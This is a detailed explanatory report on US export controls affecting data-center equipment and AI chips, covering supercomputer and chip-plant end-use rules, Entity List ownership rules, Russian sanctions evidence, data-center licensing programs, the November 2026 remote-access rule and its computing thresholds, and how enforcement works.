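Even when a site qualifies, the rule applies only to listed goods. BIS's *"Supercomputer," "advanced-node integrated circuits," and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls* lists them by classification, with six entries for chips and six, mostly overlapping, for computers, electronic assemblies and components. The entries include the lower-tier 4A994 and the encryption entries 5A002 and 5A992, but not 5A991, 1B999 or EAR99. An exporter may therefore ship chillers, transformers, plain cables, and most optical modules to a Chinese supercomputer whose owner is not on the Entity List.

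Small differences between products can determine whether an exporter needs a license. A general-purpose cold plate stays outside the rule, while one shaped for a particular server may need a license as a 4A994 component. Encryption can make a similar difference for network switches. An exporter can normally ship an encrypting switch to China under License Exception ENC, but no license exception overrides the supercomputer rule, so the exporter needs a license if the switch counts as a component of the supercomputer. A switch without encryption falls under 5A991 and still doesn't need a license.

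BIS has made the meaning of "component" less clear. When a company asked about stand-alone storage equipment classified under 5A002, BIS replied that such equipment is neither a computer nor a component of one, but that it is a component for the part of the rule about incorporating items into supercomputers. An exporter of storage equipment would be wise to ask BIS for an advisory opinion.

The rule is strict for the equipment it covers. BIS refused companies' request to repair goods they had lawfully sold before October 2022, because a steady supply of parts keeps the machines running. It presumes denial of a license application if the operator is headquartered in China, and approval if the operator is based in the United States or a close partner country and has no Chinese majority owner. If a foreign-made product that is not subject to the license requirement does the same job, BIS reviews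 the application case by case. This provision makes foreign availability part of the licensing decision, and it would apply to many ordinary servers.

BIS can also notify an exporter that any item subject to the EAR, even one not on the list, such as a chiller, needs a license for a particular customer because there is an unacceptable risk that the item will end up in a supercomputer. The notice applies only to the companies that receive it, unless BIS publishes it as an amendment to the regulations.

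The chip-factory rule in the same section is much broader, covering every item subject to the EAR that will help develop or produce chips at a Chinese plant making advanced ones. BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for "Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items"* (2023) confirms that this includes EAR99 technology, even maintenance instructions. One company asked BIS to exclude storage, networking, and building systems such as chillers, pumps and clean-room temperature controls. BIS declined, saying it took "an expansive view" of what counts as use in development or production.

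BIS's *FAQs for Interim Final Rule* treats each building on a campus as a separate facility. A supplier can therefore sell a chiller for a building that makes only older chips, but it would struggle to justify selling a central cooling plant that also serves an advanced building. The same American chiller needs a license if it is for an advanced chip plant but not if it is for a supercomputer. The November 2026 rule on data centers that serve Chinese customers, which Morrison Foerster describes, doesn't close this gap because it covers only advanced chips, the servers that contain them, and related software and technology.

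### What the exporter has to know

End-use controls depend on what the exporter knows, because a server's classification doesn't change when it is installed in a supercomputer facility. The government may infer that knowledge from the exporter's "conscious disregard" or "willful avoidance" of facts.

A Chinese operator can buy servers for a site below 100 petaflops and later add equipment from another supplier until the site exceeds the limit. Exporters told BIS that this made a one-time customer statement unreliable, and asked it to publish a list of known supercomputers. BIS said it would add supercomputer operators to the Entity List as it identified them. It expects companies to evaluate the information they receive in the normal course of business, but not to collect a statement from every computer user in China. In its guidance on due diligence, BIS mentions public information, the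 capability of the product, market data and end-use statements.

A distributor might receive an order for 300 ordinary servers from a Chinese research institute. If the institute has announced a 200-petaflop machine, the distributor can't ignore the announcement just because the purchase order is marked "office use." If the distributor makes a reasonable check and finds no sign of such a project, the sale is lawful even if the institute builds one two years later. The same conclusion wouldn't automatically apply to spare parts sold after the project becomes public.

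BIS agreed that the rule does not cover equipment for a supercomputer manufacturer's office network if the equipment plays no part in developing, building or running supercomputers. But the exporter has to examine how the office network relates to that work before relying on this exclusion.

### Listing the supercomputing centers

If a buyer's Entity List entry covers all items subject to the EAR, the exporter can skip most of this analysis, because every such item needs a license, even ordinary screws. The requirement also applies when the listed organization is the purchaser or an intermediary in someone else's transaction.

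In February 2015 BIS listed China's National University of Defense Technology and the national supercomputing centers in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin. It believed China was using their Tianhe supercomputers, which ran on Intel processors, for work on nuclear explosives. Intel could no longer supply processors for a planned upgrade of Tianhe-2, then the fastest computer in the world. The university designed its own accelerator instead and completed the upgrade two to three years late. In the meantime another Chinese supercomputer, Sunway TaihuLight, became the fastest in the world using Chinese processors.

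In June 2019 BIS moved on to the companies that build such machines, listing Sugon, a maker of servers and supercomputers, and several related chip designers. In April 2021 it added four more national supercomputing centers, in Jinan, Shenzhen, Wuxi and Zhengzhou, along with the processor designer Phytium and two other chip organizations. In March 2023 it added Inspur, one of the world's largest server makers.

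In October 2022 BIS also tightened the entries of 28 Chinese organizations that were already on the list, marking them with what is called footnote 4. Berkeley Lab's *U.S. Drops New Export Controls on the Chinese Semiconductor* explains that these organizations already faced a license requirement for everything subject to the EAR. The change extended that requirement to certain foreign-made goods through a version of the foreign direct product rule.

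Footnote 4 can affect a sale even when the listed company is not involved in it. One commenter asked BIS about an independent firm that buys a listed company's hardware, installs a foreign-made part, and sells the modified hardware to someone else. BIS said the license requirement still applies to a covered part, because installing it continues the production of the listed company's product. A Malaysian integrator that fits foreign-made network adapters into Sugon servers for a local customer could therefore need a US license for the adapters.

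### Subsidiaries and the 50 percent rule

For most of the list's history, an entry for an organization did not cover its legally separate subsidiaries unless BIS named them too. After Inspur Group entered the list in 2023, American suppliers could still deal with many of its subsidiaries, subject to the usual checks. BIS added six of them in March 2025.

In September 2025 BIS adopted the Affiliates Rule, which automatically extends the restrictions to any foreign company owned 50 percent or more by listed parties. According to Kharon, a company that sells data on sanctions risks, the rule adds together the shares of all listed owners, even if they are unrelated and appear on different US lists. The lists include the Entity List, the Military End-User List, which restricts a narrower range of goods, and part of the Treasury Department's sanctions list.

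Suppose one listed company owns 35 percent of a Chinese cloud provider and another owns 15 percent. Together they own 50 percent, so the provider is restricted. If the provider owns half of a data-center operator, the operator is restricted too, because the test at each level is whether restricted companies own at least half. It doesn't matter that the two listed companies indirectly own only 25 percent of the operator.

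The restrictions apply to a listed company's subsidiaries but not to its parents, and they depend on ownership alone. A data center that a listed company controls through a 40 percent stake doesn't fall under the rule, though BIS treats a large minority stake as a warning sign. An exporter that knows a buyer has a listed owner must find out how much the owner holds. If it can't, it needs a license. This is hard in the data-center business, where investment funds and local governments often hold sites through several layers of companies.

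The rule was in force for only about six weeks. BIS suspended it on November 10, 2025 as part of a trade deal with China, according to *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* (Egan, Fisch and colleagues, 2025). The rule was to return automatically a year later, but BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continued the suspension through January 10, 2027. On the day this extension took effect, China's commerce ministry announced a two-month extension of its own suspension of a ban on dual-use exports to 16 American organizations, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). The ministry tied its extension to the latest round of trade talks.

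As of December 2026, an American company may sell cooling pumps to an unlisted subsidiary of a listed server maker, unless it knows that the pumps will go on to the parent. According to Kharon, BIS has also warned that an exporter would probably be in violation if the subsidiary was acting as an agent, front or shell for a listed company. Because the rule could return in January, a supplier with a two-year contract has reason to check now who owns its customer.

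### Russia: control by customs code

Country controls require the least knowledge about the customer. The United States has long had near-total embargoes on Cuba, Iran and North Korea, but Russia is the better test of country controls on data-center equipment, because it had a modern cloud industry and lost access to most Western suppliers within a few months in 2022.

Since April 2022, every item on the Commerce Control List has needed a US license for Russia and Belarus. That includes the lower-tier entries that hardly matter for China, such as those covering ordinary servers, switches, optical modules and large chillers. EAR99 goods were harder to control because no entry on the list describes them, so BIS used customs codes to identify the ones that need a license. Nearly every country uses the same six-digit codes for traded goods, and exporters already have to put them on customs declarations.

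The first US list of industrial goods, in May 2022, named selected tariff codes. A year later BIS expanded it to all of chapters 84 (machinery), 85 (electrical equipment) and 90 (optical and measuring instruments), which cover almost everything in a data center. The United States, the European Union, Japan and the United Kingdom also share a list of 50 high-priority codes for goods that Russia needs for its weapons, and some data-center equipment is on it.

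| Equipment | Usual customs code | In the three US chapters? | On the shared high-priority list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centrifugal pump | 8413.70 | Yes | No |
| Chiller | 8418.69 | Yes | No |
| Heat exchanger | 8419.50 | Yes | No |
| Server | 8471.50 | Yes | Yes |
| Generator set | 8502 | Yes | No |
| Large transformer | 8504.21 to 8504.23 | Yes | No |
| Uninterruptible power supply or rectifier | 8504.40 | Yes | Yes |
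| Switch, router or optical module | 8517.62 | Yes | Yes |
| Optical-fiber cable | 8544.70 | Yes | No |
| Empty steel rack | Often 9403.20, metal furniture | No | No |

Customs codes are easy to check, but a single code can cover very different products. Code 8517.62, for example, covers both 400-gigabit data-center switches and smartwatches. When the aim is to cut off a whole economy, restricting smartwatches too does little harm, and US law can make exceptions for consumer goods. A control meant to stop AI data centers without affecting hospitals and telephone companies would also need technical limits.

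The EU's main regulation on Russia bans exports and then allows exceptions, rather than starting with a license requirement. It has separate annexes for dual-use goods, advanced technology, and goods that could strengthen Russian industry. The industrial annex also uses customs codes but covers only selected products and product groups, so a European supplier has to look up each pump or chiller. In December 2022 the EU extended its bans to generators, laptops, hard drives and other computer parts. Later packages added batteries and more electrical equipment. The bans usually also cover technical assistance and financing for the same goods.

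The EU and the United States also restricted services used to design and run data centers in Russia. In October 2022 the EU banned architectural, engineering and IT consulting services for the Russian government and for companies established in Russia. The United States banned architecture and engineering services to anyone in Russia from June 2023, and IT consulting and design from September 2024. American engineers therefore generally can't plan a data center's cooling in Moscow, though they may do so for a cloud company in Shanghai. The 2024 measures also covered support and cloud services for business-management and design software. BIS added a license requirement for the software itself, including programs for computer-aided design, building modeling and maintenance scheduling.

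### What happened to Russian supply

Russian companies felt the loss of supply early. Yandex, the country's largest internet company, told investors in March 2022 that its data centers and other technology would let it operate normally for at least 12 to 18 months, but a long interruption in server deliveries could hurt it after that. Export controls were only part of the cause of the supply loss. Dell, Cisco and other Western suppliers stopped sales or left Russia, often going further than the law required, and banking sanctions made payments difficult.

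The most detailed evidence comes from Russian customs records. *Challenges of Export Controls Enforcement* (Bilousova, Hilgenstock and colleagues, 2024), a Kyiv School of Economics study, tracked individual shipments of goods on the high-priority list and of a wider group of critical components. In the first ten months of 2023, Russia imported $8.8 billion of the high-priority goods, only 10 percent less than before the full sanctions. Imports of the wider group fell by 29 percent, to about $22 billion. Companies headquartered in the sanctioning countries still accounted for more than 40 percent of the high-priority goods by value, although many of these goods were made elsewhere.

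Nathaniel Sher of the Carnegie Endowment (2024), in *Behind the Scenes*, found that China supplied about 90 percent of Russia's high-priority imports in 2023. Customs records can list a Western brand as the producer of such goods and China as the place they came from. A ban on direct sales is easy to enforce, but it can still leave the final buyer with much of what it wants because goods can arrive through another country.

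Sanctioned goods could also reach Russia through its smaller neighbors. *The Eurasian Roundabout* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov, 2023) compared Western exports of sanctioned and unsanctioned goods to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan before and after the invasion of Ukraine. Exports of sanctioned goods rose more, as one would expect if traders were sending them on to Russia. A general boom in those economies would have raised both groups. But the amounts were small compared with the trade that had stopped. EU exports to Kyrgyzstan rose from less than €0.3 billion in 2021 to about €2.7 billion in 2023, while EU exports to Russia fell by about €51 billion. Even if all the additional goods had gone on to Russia, they would have replaced about 5 percent of the loss.

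Russia also paid more. In 2025 the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies compared the prices of Chinese exports to Russia with the prices of similar exports to other countries. Between 2021 and 2024, the price of goods under Western export controls rose by 87 percent for Russia and by 9 percent for other buyers. The relative increase is

1.87 ÷ 1.09 = 1.72.

Russia received about 58 percent of the goods it would have received for the same money if its prices had risen only as much as everyone else's. Trade values therefore understate the effect of the controls, because a 10 percent fall in spending can accompany a much larger fall in the quantity of goods. Some of the price increase may reflect a shift to better products within a customs code, since Russian buyers could no longer get the Western versions.

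The best-known case involving AI servers went through India. Bloomberg reported in October 2024 that Shreya Life Sciences, an Indian pharmaceutical company, had shipped 1,111 of Dell's most advanced servers to Russia between April and August, for about $300 million. Each server holds eight Nvidia H100s or comparable AMD chips, so the shipments contained 8,888 processors. If they were all H100s, their combined peak 64-bit performance was nearly 600 petaflops, about six times the limit in the supercomputer definition. Each server sold for about $270,000, close to the normal market price, so going by these figures the buyer paid little extra to evade the controls.

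Yet there is little sign of large computing projects in Russia. In late 2024 its fastest machine on the Top500 ranking was still Yandex's Chervonenkis, installed in 2021. The ranking is voluntary, and a Russian operator with smuggled hardware has good reason not to enter. Russia also had less money for AI than China or the United States, and many of its engineers had left. None of the trade studies separates data centers from other buyers, or reports what happened to supplies of chillers and transformers.

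### From Russia to China

The Russian case is good evidence that a broad coalition can quickly stop most direct trade and raise the price of the remaining supply. Nearly forty governments joined the controls, including those of all the main Western countries that supply servers and network equipment. The case is also good evidence that small, valuable goods still get through. Two thousand servers are enough for a respectable AI laboratory, and traders can move that many through a few companies in a third country. A developer that needs several hundred thousand processors would find this harder, because shipments on that scale are difficult to hide and more likely to exhaust middlemen's supply.

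The comparison with Russia fails for the rest of the data center, because Russia replaced Western goods largely by turning to China, which already makes its own transformers, chillers, batteries and optical modules. A Chinese operator that lost its American pump supplier could buy from a domestic one, without a middleman or a payment through a wary foreign bank. Prices would probably rise much less than they did in Russia, and for some goods they might not rise at all.

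The costs would also differ. In 2021, the United States exported $6.4 billion of goods to Russia and $151 billion to China. American companies could give up the Russian market with little damage, and few allied governments had to choose between Russia and a major export industry. Russia's main leverage was energy, which mattered far more to Europe than to the United States, whereas China supplies parts that American data centers need.

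The Russian results are also hard to apply to China because they depended partly on financial pressure. In December 2023 the United States threatened to sanction foreign banks that handled payments for Russia's military industry, and Chinese shipments of high-priority goods to Russia fell over the next few months. Part of the effect that trade studies attribute to export controls therefore came from banks' fear of losing access to the dollar. A policy toward China that used only customs codes would lack that pressure, and threatening China's own banks with sanctions would be a far larger step than restricting the sale of cooling equipment.

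## Licenses for data centers abroad and for remote access

Most export controls apply when an item crosses a border or changes hands, so a Chinese company can avoid them by renting chips abroad instead of buying them. It can train a model on H200s in Malaysia from an office in Shenzhen, and only the finished model has to enter China. In response, BIS began offering advance approval to individual data centers abroad in 2024, with conditions on who may use them. In November 2026 it also began requiring licenses for advanced chips going to foreign data centers that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

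### Approving a data center in advance

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) opened its Data Center Validated End User (VEU) program in October 2024. The program lets approved operators receive controlled equipment at named sites without a separate license for each shipment. According to *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (BIS, 2024), the agency adapted it from an older program for companies in China and India. Under the older program, Intel's factory in Dalian could receive the fluorocarbon coolants controlled under 1C006.d and the pumps and heat exchangers controlled under 2B350.

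Operators, exporters and reexporters can all apply. The data center must be in a country to which shipments of advanced chips need a license, but not one in Country Group D:5, which includes China. In 2024 the eligible countries were mostly in the Middle East and Central Asia.

Besides chips, the authorization covers everything on the Commerce Control List that is necessary for a data center and needs a license for the destination country, except certain military items and goods controlled for missile or crime-control reasons. Depending on the country, that could include an encrypting switch, a titanium heat exchanger or a high-stability power supply.

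In return, the applicant must give BIS a list of its current and potential customers and disclose its dealings with organizations on US restricted lists. It must describe its physical security, its network, its employees' access to the machines, and how it keeps prohibited vendors out of the supply chain. It must also explain how much computing power each intended use requires. Officials from Commerce, Defense, Energy and State consider both the company's record and whether its government has given assurances about the safe use of the technology.

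BIS can set further conditions in the approval letter, such as barring anyone who works for a listed organization from using the site, or capping the computing power that the operator provides to countries of concern. Twice a year the operator reports its inventory, its customers and what they use the machines for, and US officials can inspect the records on site. The operator may move equipment between its own approved sites in the same country, but it needs separate permission to send anything abroad.

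Unlike an ordinary license, which covers a particular transaction, this one creates a continuing relationship between BIS and the facility. It suits only large operators with cooperative governments, and BIS expected just ten applications. An operator that BIS turns down can still apply for ordinary licenses.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025 the Biden administration tried to extend facility approvals to most of the world. Its AI Diffusion Rule combined a worldwide license requirement for the more powerful chips and servers with new data-center authorizations and a control on closed AI model weights, as Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) explains. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and closed weights are those the developer has not published. The control applied to models trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations,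 according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*.

The rule sorted countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 close allies faced few limits, arms-embargoed countries faced a presumption of denial, and all other countries were subject to quotas. A company from the top tier could apply to become a Universal Validated End User, which gave it a single authorization for its data centers, according to *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES C76* (2025), a Census Bureau notice to exporters. It could then place up to 25 percent of its AI computing power outside the top tier, and up to 7 percent in any one middle-tier country. Companies from the middle tier could apply for a National authorization, which allowed roughly 320,000 advanced GPUs per country over two years. Orders of up to about 1,700 GPUs needed no license.

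These quotas limited how much computing power a country could have, whoever the customers were. A data center serving Malaysian hospitals would have counted toward them in the same way as one serving a Chinese AI developer. Companies were due to start complying with most of the rule on May 15, 2025. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it, but BIS took another eighteen months to remove it from the regulations.

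In the meantime, BIS dealt with remote access piecemeal. Its January 2026 conditions for selling H200s to China require recipients to screen their own customers. According to Morgan Lewis, the main concern was remote users who were on US restricted lists or had ties to foreign militaries. In May 2026, BIS confirmed that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies still needed licenses for advanced chips. Some data centers had presumably received chips without a license. BIS told "bona fide operators" that they could keep using and servicing their chips until further notice, but Holland & Knight (2026) points out that it did not define the term.

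Lawyers read this guidance differently. In *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement*, Propst, Capobianco and colleagues took it as a sign that continued operation would not break the EAR's general ban on dealing in illegally exported goods. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) noted that BIS had also reminded companies how to report their own violations, which might point to stricter enforcement.

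### Chips for data centers with Chinese customers

Under the rule of November 19, 2026, licensing depends on the customer rather than on country quotas. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) normally writes the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), but its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes this rule as written by the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, and at their direction.

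The main provision, section 744.24, is an end-use control. A seller needs a license for advanced chips or AI servers if it knows they will go into a data center providing "significant" computing power to a company headquartered in Macau or Country Group D:5. The same applies if the company's ultimate parent is headquartered there. The data center can be in any foreign country, including a close ally such as Japan. BIS reviews applications case by case.

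The provision covers direct and indirect access, so an operator can't avoid it by renting to a Singaporean reseller that it knows will serve a Chinese developer. It also covers computing power provided "for" such a company, which seems to include a contractor training a model on its behalf.

The control also applies after delivery. If a data center later starts providing significant computing power to a Chinese company, the data center's owner or operator then needs a license, even if someone else imported the chips. Morrison Foerster adds that the *de minimis* rule, which normally exempts foreign goods with little American content, does not lift the control. A covered American chip is still controlled after a foreign manufacturer builds it into a server.

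The list of goods is much shorter than in the Data Center VEU program. It leaves out high-bandwidth memory sold separately, ordinary switches, optical modules and cooling equipment. This rule therefore doesn't require an American supplier to get a license to ship chillers to a Malaysian data center that mainly serves Chinese customers.

### How much computing power is significant

The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), the measure that BIS also uses for individual chips. A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of calculations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works with. An H200 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit calculations per second, so its TPP is

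1,979 × 8 = 15,832.

Dividing 12 million by 15,832 gives 757.96, so 758 H200s are just enough to exceed the limit.

| Processor | TPP of each | Number that exceeds the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 (2020) | 4,992 | 2,404 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| B300 in a GB300 rack | About 60,000 | About 200, or three racks |

That is a small amount by industry standards. The 758 H200s would fit in 95 servers drawing about 1 megawatt, less than 1 percent of the power of the average site in Epoch AI's count. They are also about half the number needed to qualify as a supercomputer under the 2022 rule for China.

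The limit makes it hard to train a leading model at one rented site, but a customer can still train smaller models and run existing ones. DeepSeek reported that the final training of its V3 model, released in December 2024, took 2.8 million GPU hours on H800s, which have about the same computing speed as H200s. The same job would take about five months on 757 GPUs. But at 40 percent utilization, those GPUs would need more than ten years to perform the 10²⁶ calculations that the Diffusion Rule used as its threshold for model weights.

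TPP measures computing speed, regardless of how long the chips are used. A company that rents 750 H200s for a year gets far more computing done than one that rents 1,000 for a week, but only the second company exceeds the limit.

Operators also have to add up capacity across "linked data centers," sites that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider whether BIS would combine them, and whether to keep Chinese customers' machines separate. BIS is less clear about how to count several unrelated Chinese customers at one site. Its summary refers to computing power for "an entity" in one place and for "companies" in another. If two Chinese companies each rent 500 H200s, neither exceeds the limit alone but together they do, so a cautious operator would count them together.

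### Recommendation systems, existing services and ownership

The license requirement does not apply to "commercial recommender systems," such as those that choose products for online shoppers or videos for social media users. BIS says these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption is very important to companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba, which run very large recommendation systems and also develop advanced AI models.

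Both kinds of work can run on the same GPUs. A company might rent 2,000 H200s to recommend videos during the day and use the idle ones to train a language model at night. The operator would need to tell the two apart, but cloud companies often promise not to look at customers' data. A contract restricting how the GPUs are used would help, as would records of network traffic and GPU activity, since large training jobs tend to occupy many processors continuously for weeks.

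Data centers that were already providing significant computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license if they want to continue. Applying by then is not enough. Those that continue without a license "face future export restrictions," which suggests that BIS would cut off their supply of new chips. A separate 30-day allowance covers certain shipments that were already on their way.

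BIS expects data centers, chip exporters and foreign chip factories to look for any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in D:5 countries or Macau. This inquiry is broader than the license requirement, which depends on where a company and its ultimate parent have their headquarters. If a Chinese fund owns 20 percent of a Singaporean AI company, the data center operator has to take note of the stake, but the stake alone does not make the company Chinese under section 744.24. Headquarters can also be hard to determine, because some AI companies with Chinese founders have moved their registered offices to Singapore while many of their engineers and managers stayed in China.

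### The five added countries

The rule's other large change is a new license requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. It depends on location, so it applies even if the data center has no Chinese customers. American-owned buyers are exempt, so a Japanese cloud company building a data center in Malaysia needs a license for its AI servers, while an American competitor there can receive the same servers without one.

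The exemption does not apply to section 744.24. An American company's data center in Malaysia still needs a license for chips that will provide significant computing power to a Chinese customer.

The Secretary of Commerce may add countries to the list after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. BIS has also threatened governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and a lower status in the US export control system. EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026) reported that Singapore was already reviewing the rule two days before it took effect.

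### A Malaysian operator with a Chinese customer

Suppose a Malaysian-owned company orders 250 servers with eight H200s each for a new data center in Johor. It plans to rent 1,000 of the 2,000 GPUs to a Singapore subsidiary of an AI developer in Shenzhen, which wants to train a language model.

The servers need a license because they are going to Malaysia and the buyer is not American, and they would need it even if every customer were Malaysian. The operator then has to trace its customer's ownership from the Singapore subsidiary to the parent in Shenzhen. The subsidiary's share of the capacity is 1,000 × 15,832, or 15.8 million TPP, so the shipment also needs a license under section 744.24. The American server company can't ignore the rental plan if the operator has mentioned it or if other facts make it highly probable.

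Small changes to the plan affect the two requirements separately.

| Change to the plan | License because of the country? | License because of the customer? |
|---|---|---|
| The subsidiary rents 600 GPUs | Yes | No: 9.5 million TPP |
| It rents 600 GPUs in Johor and 600 at a linked site | Yes | Yes: 19 million TPP |
| It uses the GPUs only to recommend videos | Yes | No |
| The operator's parent company is American | No, but the seller must report the shipment | Yes |
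| The operator is German-owned and the site is in Germany | No | Yes |

The deadline for getting a license also depends on when the subsidiary rents the GPUs. If the servers were already in Johor and the subsidiary was renting 1,000 GPUs before the rule appeared, the operator has until February 17, 2027 to get a license for the service. If the subsidiary rents 600 GPUs now and asks for another 400 next summer, the operator needs a license before agreeing to the increase, even though no equipment will move.

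If the Shenzhen company's subsidiary instead buys the servers and runs its own data center, it needs a license for even one H200 under the older requirement for Chinese-owned buyers, and BIS presumes denial. BIS reviews the rental of a thousand H200s in Malaysia case by case, so the rules are now more lenient for a Chinese company that rents the chips than for one that owns them.

### Is remote use an export?

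In January 2009 BIS issued an opinion that providing computing capacity through a grid or cloud was not subject to the EAR, and it repeated this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. The EAR apply to goods, software and technology, but computing time is a service, and a server in Malaysia stays there when a customer sends it data and gets results back.

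The November rule narrows that position, but BIS still does not treat the customer's login as an export. It regulates the movement of the chips based on how they will be used on arrival, as it does for supercomputers and weapons programs. This is a familiar legal approach for new shipments, and BIS calls the rule "a logical extension of existing controls."

The argument is harder to make for chips that are already in place. The Export Control Reform Act also lets BIS control transfers within a foreign country, which include a change in an item's end use or end user. BIS can argue that a server's end use changes when it starts training models for a Chinese company. An operator could reply that it still uses the server to rent out computing power and is still the end user.

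Services that began before the rule are even harder to treat as illegal transfers, because neither the location nor the use of the chips has changed. That may be why BIS threatens their operators with future export restrictions instead.

Morrison Foerster also says that some of BIS's statements about the legal status of earlier data centers that gave Chinese companies remote access are "contestable." The issue may depend on the meaning of "for" in BIS's description of the older license requirement, which it says covers exports "for" companies with headquarters in D:5 countries. If that includes chips that a Malaysian operator bought to serve a Chinese tenant, some past shipments may have been illegal. If it means only chips delivered to the Chinese company or its subsidiaries, they were not illegal.

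A court may never settle these questions. The Administrative Procedure Act, which companies normally use to challenge federal regulations, largely does not apply to BIS's export controls, so a challenger would probably have to show that BIS had exceeded its authority under the Export Control Reform Act or violated the Constitution.

### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has considered giving BIS clearer authority over remote access. The House's *Remote Access Security Act* would add remote access to the activities that the Export Control Reform Act lets the Commerce Department regulate. The bill defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item through a network from another location, if the Secretary of Commerce determines that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The bill itself would not ban anything, and BIS would have to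 write regulations. BIS would also have to keep two congressional committees informed, but would not need their approval.

The bill could cover computers that the November rule does not. The rule applies to chips that leave the United States or change use abroad, so it does not cover a Chinese company renting H200s in Virginia. Under the bill, BIS could require a license for that rental based on the foreign customer's access alone.

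Supporters in the House described the existing law as a loophole. Representative Bill Huizenga said in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either." Representative Gabe Amo said current law did not explicitly cover remote access, and blamed President Trump for repealing the Diffusion Rule without a replacement. These remarks could help a company challenging the November rule, since they suggest that BIS needed a new law. BIS could answer that the bill concerns access itself, while the rule relies on the agency's existing power over hardware.

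The House passed the bill 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to The Lobby's tracking page, *Remote Access Security Act*. It then went to the Senate Banking Committee, which already had a companion bill from Senator David McCormick. PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood* and WTFVote's *Remote Access Security Act* show both bills still in committee. Unless enacted, they will lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

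In June 2026, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar proposed a more modest measure, the Cloud Security Act. IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026) reports that it would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse of their services to the Commerce Department. The bill would give BIS information about data centers in the United States but no new power to stop them from serving a customer.

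### Objections to the rule

The rule took effect on the day it was published, before companies had a chance to comment. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that it runs to 132 pages. BIS relied on the Export Control Reform Act, which exempts it from the usual notice period, and is accepting comments until January 19, 2027. Advance notice would have given Chinese companies time to sign contracts and operators time to stock up on chips. But comments in January will come too late to help an operator that needs a license by mid-February. Morrison Foerster expects the 12 million limit and the method of combining linked sites to be central issues for the industry. Compliance will also cost money, especially for operators that have never had to trace their customers' owners.

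Another objection is that renting may be the safer way for a Chinese company to use American chips. An operator in Malaysia can cut off a tenant that turns out to work for the military, while nobody can retrieve a chip from Shenzhen. The rental income also goes to companies outside China. These advantages are real, but the operator has to notice the misuse in time. The customer can copy a trained model's files to China within hours, and cutting off access afterward doesn't bring them back. BIS is concerned that such models could support cyberattacks, disinformation and the development of weapons. Case-by-case review at least lets BIS approve tenants that seem harmless.

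The rule could also push Chinese customers toward Huawei, though probably not quickly, since Huawei can't yet meet demand even within China. Operators in Southeast Asia that built data centers with Chinese tenants in mind would be hurt sooner. EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry threatened to retaliate if Washington acted unilaterally.

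Supporters of stricter controls can point to gaps in the rule. A Chinese developer could rent 700 H200s from each of ten unrelated operators without exceeding the limit at any of them. Combining the sites for one training job would be slow and awkward, though exchanging data between sites less often would help. Running a finished model for customers would be easy, because each site can answer requests independently. The developer could also rent in the United States. BIS says it aims to treat remote access more like physical shipments, and by that standard the rule makes sense, since H200 sales to China also get case-by-case review. Case-by-case review also means that the rule can be only as strict as BIS's licensing decisions, and the administration has already shown that it is willing to let Chinese companies have H200s.

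## How the controls are enforced

Licensing exports of AI servers does little to keep them out of China if buyers can move them there later. American officials see only parts of a server's route and depend on the seller for most of what they know about the rest.

### One order, from sale to inspection

The order for the data center in Johor described earlier, 250 servers with eight H200s each, would pass through seven steps.

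| Step | Who is responsible | What they may not know |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | Manufacturer and exporter | Very little, for a standard server |
| Customer screening | Exporter | Who owns the buyer, and who will use the servers |
| License | BIS, with the Departments of State, Defense and Energy | Whether the buyer's statements are true |
| Export filing | Exporter or its freight forwarder | Where the servers will go after the first delivery |
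| Delivery check | Exporter, by choice or as a license condition | Whether the buyer has installed the servers |
| Later inspection | BIS officers, usually with the host government's consent | Where the servers were before the visit and will be after it |
| Investigation and penalty | BIS agents, the FBI, Homeland Security Investigations and federal prosecutors | What records and witnesses abroad would show |

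Customer screening is the first weak point. The exporter checks the buyer's name against the government's lists of restricted parties, but a company registered last month won't be on them.

The export filing has gaps too. The exporter reports the value, quantity, classification, license and recipient through an electronic system that customs officers can search, but doesn't have to give the servers' serial numbers. A sale within the United States needs no export filing, and neither does a later shipment from one foreign country to another, even if that shipment needs a license. If the manufacturer first sends the servers to its own plant in Taiwan, the American filing may cover only that trip.

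After delivery, the parties must keep their records for five years, but most buyers have no general duty to report where a server is. BIS can send an officer to check in person. Since October 2022, its policy has been to put a company on a warning list, the Unverified List, if the host government prevents a check for 60 days. If the government prevents the check for another 60 days, the policy is to move the company to the Entity List.

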